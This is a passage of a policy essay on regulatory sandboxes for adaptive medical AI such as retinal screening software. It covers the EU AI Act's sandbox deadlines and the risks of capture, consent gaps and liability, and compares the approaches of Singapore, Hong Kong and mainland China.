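*Article 57* originally required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026, but CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* gives the new deadline as August 2027.

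| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The wider provisions on real-world testing start to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Each member state must have set up a sandbox |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the listed sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* confirms the first of these dates. The EU's AI Office may also open its own sandbox. The law firm CMS, writing before the amendments passed, expected this from 2028. The sandbox would cover only systems that the Office supervises, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so most retinal screening software would probably fall outside it.

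### Capture by firms

A company in a sandbox knows its product better than the regulator does, supplies much of the data and works with the regulator's staff for months. The staff may come to see the product as the company does. A regulator that has promoted its sandbox also has a reason to want the products in it to succeed.

In 2023, Ho returned to his worry about "light-touch" regulation, naming Google's DeepMind and China's SenseTime as examples of private dominance and arguing that regulators should lead in bringing in the wider public. He objects to letting interest groups choose which risks get attention and what counts as progress, not to commercial interests as such. The 2020 insurance article contains a similar warning that market forces alone cannot protect the public. But in 2024, Ho and Caals did not apply these warnings to sandboxes, and they gave more attention to the danger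 of over-regulation.

The danger grows if sandboxes shape the rules for everyone. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation on sandboxes. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, welcomes it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. If the evidence for simplification comes mainly from companies that chose to enter a sandbox, regulators will hear more about burdensome rules than about the patients those rules protected. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) objects for a different reason, arguing that the Act's constant experimentation makes the law less stable.

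One defence of sandboxes is that regulators and companies already negotiate in private, as FDA and IDx did over the targets for the IDx-DR trial, and a written plan at least records what they agreed. The Act also requires fair and transparent criteria for entry. This defence is good if outsiders can see the plan, but otherwise the sandbox only prolongs the private negotiation.

### Patients exposed before the evidence is complete

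The European Society of Radiology raises this objection in *Guiding AI in radiology*, warning that large-scale testing under limited regulation could harm patients when an algorithm fails and threaten their privacy. Yet it also points out that radiology software needs testing on varied equipment and patients at sites in several countries, so one national sandbox would not be enough. The same problem arises in the retinopathy example, where a small test may not detect a decline and a test large enough to detect it exposes many more people.

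Ho and Caals describe the Act's safeguards, including the duty to report incidents, but they don't discuss this trade-off. Their best reply would be that ordinary approval also exposes patients to products with incomplete evidence. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* finds that the overwhelming majority of FDA-cleared AI devices have no linked prospective study of whether patients do better. A sandbox that follows patients could produce better evidence than many approved products have.

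This shows that the usual standard is low, which is a weak reason to relax it further. The reply is stronger when a sandbox adds protection, as when specialists read every photograph. Not every programme has such a safeguard. According to *Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers*, FDA introduced a pilot in 2025 that lets companies provide care with innovative digital devices while collecting performance data, and the agency refrains from enforcing certain requirements. Patients in the pilot may depend on the device during the test, so the quality of monitoring matters much more.

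### Responsibility for harm

Suppose the program misses a patient's retinopathy and the patient loses vision. The company built the software, the clinic used it and the regulator approved the plan, so each can blame the others.

The Act settles part of this by keeping companies in a sandbox liable under existing EU and national law for damage to third parties. Authorities may not fine a company under the Act if it kept to the sandbox plan and followed their guidance in good faith, but an injured person can still claim compensation. The protection from fines currently has limited value for device makers because the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to them until August 2028.

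Ho and Caals report both rules and also write that the parties need accountability mechanisms "to avoid fault finding or blame attribution that could hold back innovation". Companies and clinics may indeed report errors more readily if they don't expect punishment, but a patient who has lost their sight needs to establish fault, or at least a defect, to be compensated. The Act preserves whatever claim the patient already had without making it easier to prove, and it does not specify how a court should treat a regulator's approval of the plan. A sandbox plan could fill much of this gap by requiring insurance and naming in advance who pays, though Ho and Caals do not propose this.

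### Weak consent

Ho and Caals emphasize consent in real-world testing. Participants must be told the test's aims, conditions and expected duration, and how to have the system's output disregarded. Ho and Caals also write that a company may test without consent if asking for it would prevent the test and the test would not harm the participant. In the Act, this exception applies only to law enforcement, so a company testing a medical device could not use it.

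There are larger gaps inside the sandbox. The Act's detailed consent rules cover real-world testing outside sandboxes. Inside one, the regulator and participants agree on safeguards case by case, although device law may separately require consent. The Act also lets companies in a sandbox reuse personal data that someone else collected for another purpose, including to improve the detection of disease. Ho and Caals list the conditions for this reuse, which do not include consent. For example, the data must stay in an isolated environment, and the processing must not lead to decisions affecting the people concerned. A company that met the conditions could train its program on old eye photographs without asking the patients.

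The case for this is that asking thousands of former patients for consent would be slow, and those who replied might differ from those who did not, which would bias the software. Strict conditions on use may also protect people better than a form they barely read. But neither the Act's conditions nor the article resolves a difficulty with adaptive software. A participant in real-world testing can withdraw and have their data deleted, but withdrawal does not undo what has already happened. If the program has already retrained on that person's photograph, deleting the photograph does not change the program, and an honest consent form would have to say so.

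### Results that stay private

Ho and Caals expect the whole regime to improve through "regulatory learning", but they do not discuss who can see the lessons. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the authority must give the company an exit report describing the activities, results and lessons. The public can read it only if both the company and the authority agree. Authorities must also publish annual reports on their sandboxes, or summaries of those reports, so some information will become public. But a company whose program performed badly has a reason to keep its exit report private, and the next company may then repeat the mistake.

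Confidentiality has a purpose, since companies might avoid sandboxes if competitors could read about their failures. Ho and Caals also repeat a warning from the philosophers Onora O'Neill and C. Thi Nguyen that transparency can encourage dishonesty or lead experts to oversimplify. Neither point justifies hiding error rates, because a regulator could publish how many cases a program missed without revealing its design.

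Device law creates another obstacle because, as Freyer and colleagues observe, the Commission's proposed definition of clinical data leaves out relevant evidence from sandboxes. A company could therefore collect results in a sandbox for a year and find that they do not count as clinical data when it applies for approval.

Britain's AI Airlock, the medicines regulator's sandbox for AI medical devices, shows why it matters that regulators publish sandbox results. According to GMJ News' *UK medicines regulator completes second phase of AI sandbox* (2026), its second phase was a 13-month real-world evaluation that ran from April 2025 to May 2026 and aimed to work out how to govern such products before formal approval. Its completion shows that a regulator can run such a programme, but patients and rival companies can't tell from that whether the products were safe. For the retinopathy program,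 a useful exit report would give the number of missed cases, how often the company had to restore an earlier version, how many patients withdrew, and which rule the regulator intends to change.

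## How the approach fits Singapore, Hong Kong and southern China

Ho's most detailed work analyses American and European rules, but he has also written about the region where he taught for many years. The *AI & Digital Health* page of the University of Hong Kong's Centre for Medical Ethics and Law, which he once co-directed, lists a 2024 chapter on convergence in the regulation of medical AI software and an article on "regulatory rule of law and AI sovereignty", which Monash University dates to 2026. Both are about the Greater Bay Area, which consists of Hong Kong, Macau and nine cities in the mainland province of Guangdong. *Existing and emerging capabilities in the governance of medical AI*, a five-page letter by Leung, Song and Ho (2024), discusses what governing medical AI requires. Ho was also a co-investigator on a project that ran from 2022 to 2024, for which the University of Hong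 Kong's page, *Regulatory Governance of AI in Medicine in the Greater Bay Area*, lists "regulatory convergence" as a keyword.

Convergence means separate regulators bring their rules closer together. They could do that with one-time approval as easily as with adaptive rules, so these works' focus on convergence doesn't imply support for sandboxes.

### Ho's argument about Hong Kong

Ho applies his ideas directly to Hong Kong in a short paper on AI in fertility treatment, published in a May 2025 conference report from the Centre for Medical Ethics and Law. He argues that Hong Kong's rules on assisted reproduction focus on giving patients enough information to consent, and do too little to produce evidence that new treatments work.

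Ho's first example is non-invasive prenatal testing, a blood test that looks for signs of Down syndrome in fetal DNA. Clinics in Hong Kong and on the mainland began offering it around 2010 and 2011. Ho cites interviews with obstetric providers in Hong Kong, some of whom saw less need for a consent procedure than with invasive tests and relied on general pamphlets. On the mainland, regulators suspended all prenatal genetic testing in 2014 because quality varied and companies made unsupported claims. They later gave conditional permits to a small number of tests, and Ho says this regulated return made it possible to gather evidence. One of the studies he cites covers 189,809 cases.

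The second example is a trial by Peter Illingworth and colleagues of software that chooses which embryo to implant. The clinical pregnancy rate was 46.5% with the software and 48.2% when embryologists chose by eye. The trial could not show non-inferiority, so it could not rule out a meaningfully worse result with the software. The software saved laboratory time but needed much more expensive equipment. Ho concludes that patients would pay far more for "almost no improvement", although the pregnancy rate was slightly lower with the software.

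In both examples, patients were paying for products that nobody had tested well enough, and a demanding one-time approval would have helped. Neither example involves a product that learned after release, so they support Ho's call for better evidence more than his case for adaptive regulation.

The paper says that clinics and regulators should continuously monitor and refine AI tools in use, and that Hong Kong should support real-world testing, but it doesn't mention sandboxes. It also makes clear, as Ho's 2021 chapter did not, that he wants to integrate research with treatment but keep the distinction between them, with randomised trials as an important source of evidence.

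Ho lists five features of a better regulatory environment, including wider participation, collaboration based on each person's role, and ethics oversight that protects participants. He also wants to judge trustworthiness by the whole environment rather than by each transaction, so that a patient would not have to work out from a consent form whether an expensive extra is worth buying.

Ho's appeal to rights has a firmer legal basis in Hong Kong and mainland China than in the United States. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which contains the right to science, applies in Hong Kong, as Ho points out, and China has also ratified it for the mainland. Singapore has not joined the covenant, so his argument can persuade policymakers there only on its merits.

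### Singapore's sandboxes

In 2018, Singapore's Ministry of Health opened a sandbox for telemedicine, in which companies offered remote consultations while the ministry worked out what rules they needed. In 2023 it began licensing these services under the Healthcare Services Act. The sandbox therefore led to permanent rules for all providers, but it tested a way of delivering care, and a video consultation with a doctor is much easier to describe in a licence than an algorithm that changes.

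A newer proposal deals with medical software itself. The Health Sciences Authority (HSA), which regulates devices, wants to exempt some AI software developed by public healthcare bodies from two requirements: a manufacturer's licence and product registration. It consulted the public from 19 May to 19 June 2025 and published its findings on 13 February 2026. Global Compliance News, which carries a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, gives these conditions:

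- The software must be in Class A or B, the two lowest of Singapore's four risk classes, and may diagnose or guide care only for non-critical conditions.
- A senior clinician in a public institution, at consultant level or above, must oversee its design, validation and output.
- The developer must attest every year that it meets ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in medical devices.
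- The institution's chief executive or the chair of its medical board must endorse the software before use.
- The institution must notify HSA before using the software on patients, and must tell patients when it will be part of their care.

A public hospital's retinal screening program could qualify if HSA placed it in Class A or B and treated retinopathy as non-critical. The hospital would then need to persuade its own consultant and chief executive, rather than HSA, that the program works before using it.

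Some respondents wanted tighter controls, including eventual registration of all software in the sandbox. Others wanted to admit private hospitals and software companies, or to let health professionals other than doctors provide the oversight. HSA limited the scheme to public healthcare for now but will consider extending it. It promised to "engage with" developers about registration once software spreads more widely across public healthcare, which is weaker than a duty to register at a stated point.

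HSA's findings set out the terms of an exemption but do not create it, and Global Compliance News still called the scheme "proposed" when it reported them. HSA describes the scheme as an expansion of exceptions already in the Health Products Act. Duties after release, such as dealing with safety problems, would remain.

The arrangement also differs from the sandboxes that Ho and Caals describe. It looks more like a standing exemption for low-risk hospital software than a time-limited experiment. The conditions include no time limit, agreed test plan or exit report, so a hospital could use its software indefinitely at one site without anyone drawing lessons for the general rules. HSA says, however, that it will monitor the outcomes and adjust its controls.

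The listed conditions also do not deal with updates. HSA's general guidelines for software devices ask makers of continuously learning products to define and control the learning process. A hospital whose program retrains every night would still need to know whether one notification covers every later version. If it does, HSA would not know how the program had changed since the notification.

### Voluntary listing in Hong Kong

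Hong Kong has no general law on the manufacture, import, supply or use of medical devices, though laws on subjects such as radiation cover some of them. Since 2004 the Department of Health has run a voluntary listing scheme. Tommy Lam, an engineer in the department, says in the Centre for Medical Ethics and Law report that the scheme combines checks before sale with controls afterwards.

In 2024 the department added a technical reference on AI devices. A company seeking to list a product must show that its training data represent the patients concerned. If the product keeps learning, the department also assesses how it will learn from real-world data. The company needs safety mechanisms and version control so that it can return to an earlier algorithm when something goes wrong. These rules address adaptive software more directly than the conditions of Singapore's sandbox, but they do not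 bind a company that never applies for listing.

Lin, in *Hong Kong paves the way for mandatory regulatory framework for medical devices*, reports that since 30 November 2023 companies that do apply have needed prior approval for major changes that affect a listed device's safety, quality or performance. Guidance from the Medical Device Division, the part of the department that runs the scheme, gives examples of changes to AI products that a company must report. These include adding oxygen readings to software that previously used scans and heart signals, and removing a specialist's review of the output. The second example would cover a retinal program that began to issue results without an eye doctor's review, even if its code had not changed.

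Under the guidance, the company should also identify the exact version it will supply in Hong Kong and provide a way to trace later ones. Software that retrains every night would produce about 365 versions a year. The company could number them all, but the department could hardly approve in advance each one that affected performance. The guidance is better suited to software that changes occasionally.

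The government plans to replace the voluntary scheme with a statutory one. In June 2024 it set up a preparatory office for a Hong Kong Centre for Medical Products Regulation, which would evaluate products itself. The consultancy Cisema reported from a forum in May 2025 that device legislation was expected within two years and that participants had discussed adaptive models for regulating AI software. Lam also writes that the framework should be "adaptive and flexible". His language resembles Ho's, but he mainly asks for rules that officials can adjust as technology changes, and he does not propose giving patients a role in oversight.

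The conference report's executive summary finds broad agreement across jurisdictions on principles including an adaptive approach that protects against harm, governance throughout a product's life, and close alignment between AI rules and device rules. Hong Kong's harder choices are which changes to a product will need approval and what the penalty will be for making them without it.

### A tool used on both sides of the border

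The mainland has built its AI rules into its binding device rules. *Regulatory Frameworks for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software in China* reports that a 2022 guideline from the National Medical Products Administration, the mainland regulator, added more detailed requirements for managing software over its whole life. Slides from Development Asia (2026) describe a similar emphasis, with specialised guidelines for AI devices in the two higher risk classes.

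Suppose a company sells a retinal screening program in Hong Kong and in Shenzhen, the neighboring mainland city, and retrains it once a year. In Hong Kong, the company needs prior approval if the program is listed and the change is major. On the mainland, according to Medtec China, whether an update needs prior approval depends on statistical significance, and one that maintains the software's original effect doesn't need it.

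If regulators apply this test on its own, a company that runs a small study is less likely to need approval. Suppose the registered version caught 364 of 400 people with retinopathy (91%) and the retrained version catches 348 of a different 400 (87%). The four-point fall is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p is about 0.07), so the company could treat the program's effect as unchanged. With 2,000 people in each group, the same fall would be highly significant. A non-inferiority test, like the one in the embryo trial, avoids this problem because the company has to rule out a meaningful loss, which is harder with a small study.

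The company could therefore end up with one version in Shenzhen and another in Hong Kong. That is manageable for a locked program with yearly releases. If the program learns continuously, the two sides also need to share patient data, which is much harder.

Zhangyu Wang and Li Du of the University of Macau set out the mainland's restrictions in the Centre for Medical Ethics and Law report. Researchers from outside a hospital must apply to see its medical records and return any they borrow within three working days. Medical institutions may not store population health information, which includes records of care, on servers outside the mainland. Patients must consent again if the purpose for which their data are used changes. Genetic data are subject to further controls. The Atlantic Council (2026) adds that mainland AI rules impose extra duties on matters such as lawful sourcing and the quality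 of training data.

Governments have eased some of this within the Greater Bay Area. Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office (2024) describes a standard contract, announced in December 2023, for sending personal information between Hong Kong and the area's mainland cities. Macau got a similar arrangement in September 2024. Wang and Du write that under Macau's version, recipients may not pass the data outside the area, and researchers must still follow the special rules on genetic data and medical records.

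A program like IDx-DR, which sends photographs to a central server, would therefore face legal problems if its server were in Hong Kong and its patients in Shenzhen. The simplest solution is to run a separate copy on each side of the border. But if each copy learns only from local patients, the two will become increasingly different, and a good result in Hong Kong will be weaker and weaker evidence that the program works in Shenzhen. Identical rules on devices would not solve this, because the obstacle is in data law.

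Some devices can enter mainland China without full mainland approval. *Cross-jurisdictional access to innovative drugs and devices*, a five-year review, explains that the scheme allowing this began as a way to give patients in the nine Guangdong cities access to treatments available in Hong Kong or Macau. Medtech Insight quoted a local expert who saw it as a possible back door into China because Hong Kong's own approvals are voluntary. The rules have since become more formal. Cisema's *Greater Bay Area* (2024) describes provincial regulations that took effect in December 2024, and its *Guangdong Releases 2026 Guideline for Importing Hong Kong and Macao Medical Devices* (2026) reports that since 8 August 2026 applicants have faced more detailed requirements on clinical need, safety data and hospital readiness.

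The scheme covers devices that patients need urgently, so a screening program for a slow disease would probably not qualify. It also offers a shorter procedure for devices that have already completed it once. That is sensible for a surgical instrument, but with adaptive software, officials would first have to decide whether this year's version is still the same device that was approved last year.

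### How the three places compare

| | Singapore's proposed sandbox | Hong Kong | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Conditional exemption from binding rules | Voluntary listing, with a statute planned | Binding device rules |
| Updates | No specific condition | Prior approval for major changes to listed devices | Approval if the effect changes significantly |
| Patients' part | Hospitals must tell them | Consent to treatment | Consent to the use of their data |
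| Responsibility for harm | Hospital leaders answer for use; no special route to compensation | Ordinary law | Claim against the maker or the hospital |

The last row matters most to someone who has lost their sight. Article 1223 of China's Civil Code lets a patient harmed by a defective device sue either its maker or the hospital without first working out which was at fault. The patient must still show that the device was defective, which is hard when the software has changed since the injury. Singapore's conditions make named leaders accountable for the decision to use a program, which may make hospitals careful but doesn't compensate the patient.

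Of Ho's requirements, the three jurisdictions come closest to meeting the one for continuing oversight, at least on paper. Hong Kong's regulators ask how a product learns, mainland China regulates software throughout its life cycle, and Singapore keeps duties in force after release. Singapore also gives clinicians a real part by requiring a consultant to oversee both the software's design and its output, which goes some way towards Ho's idea of role-based collaboration.

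None of the three systems gives patients the role in making decisions that Ho asks for. Patients still only respond to decisions that others have made, and Ho's account of prenatal testing shows how little say this can give them in a busy clinic. Adding a patient representative to the committee that sets a program's minimum accuracy would be a modest change to any of these systems, and would fit his argument better than a longer consent form.

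### Are sandboxes easier to run in a small system?

A sandbox is probably easier to run where a few public bodies provide much of the care. HSA can reach every eligible developer through a small number of hospital groups, each with a chief executive who can stop a program. Each group also holds its patients' later records, so it can find out whether those the software cleared turned out to be ill.

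A large hospital system also helps. Hong Kong's Hospital Authority, which runs the city's public hospitals, uses an AI model on about 2,000 chest X-rays a day, according to Donald Mak of the Digital Policy Office in the conference report. If 5% of them show a disease that the model should catch, that gives about 3,000 cases a month, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about one percentage point. The six-clinic sandbox described earlier had only about 50 cases. Radiologists would still have to establish the true diagnoses, but a large public system could spread that work across many hospitals.

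The risk of capture takes a different form under Singapore's proposal, because public institutions develop the software, use it and attest to its quality, and the regulator belongs to the same government. Capture could therefore happen without any lobbying by companies. A hospital group that has spent years on a program will be reluctant to report that it performs worse than a doctor, and HSA may be reluctant to embarrass a public hospital. Ho's warnings about private companies setting the agenda do not quite cover this case, but his remedy of bringing in people from outside would.

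The preparatory office for Hong Kong's new regulator is part of a policy to make the city a "Health and Medical Innovation Hub". In *A collaborative academic vision for Hong Kong's medical device regulatory transformation*, Chan, Yip and Chiu (2026) describe a strong drive to innovate and more than 4,600 start-ups in 2024, up 10% from the year before. A regulator that is expected to attract companies will find it harder to turn them away, and in a small city the experts it consults may also be developing the products.

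These systems seem better placed to run a sandbox than to oversee one, because they can collect good evidence cheaply but have fewer independent people to judge it. Singapore could reduce this problem by having clinicians from a different hospital group check each program's missed cases, and by publishing the results. It would need to do so before admitting private developers, because a company that joins later will expect the same terms as the public hospitals.
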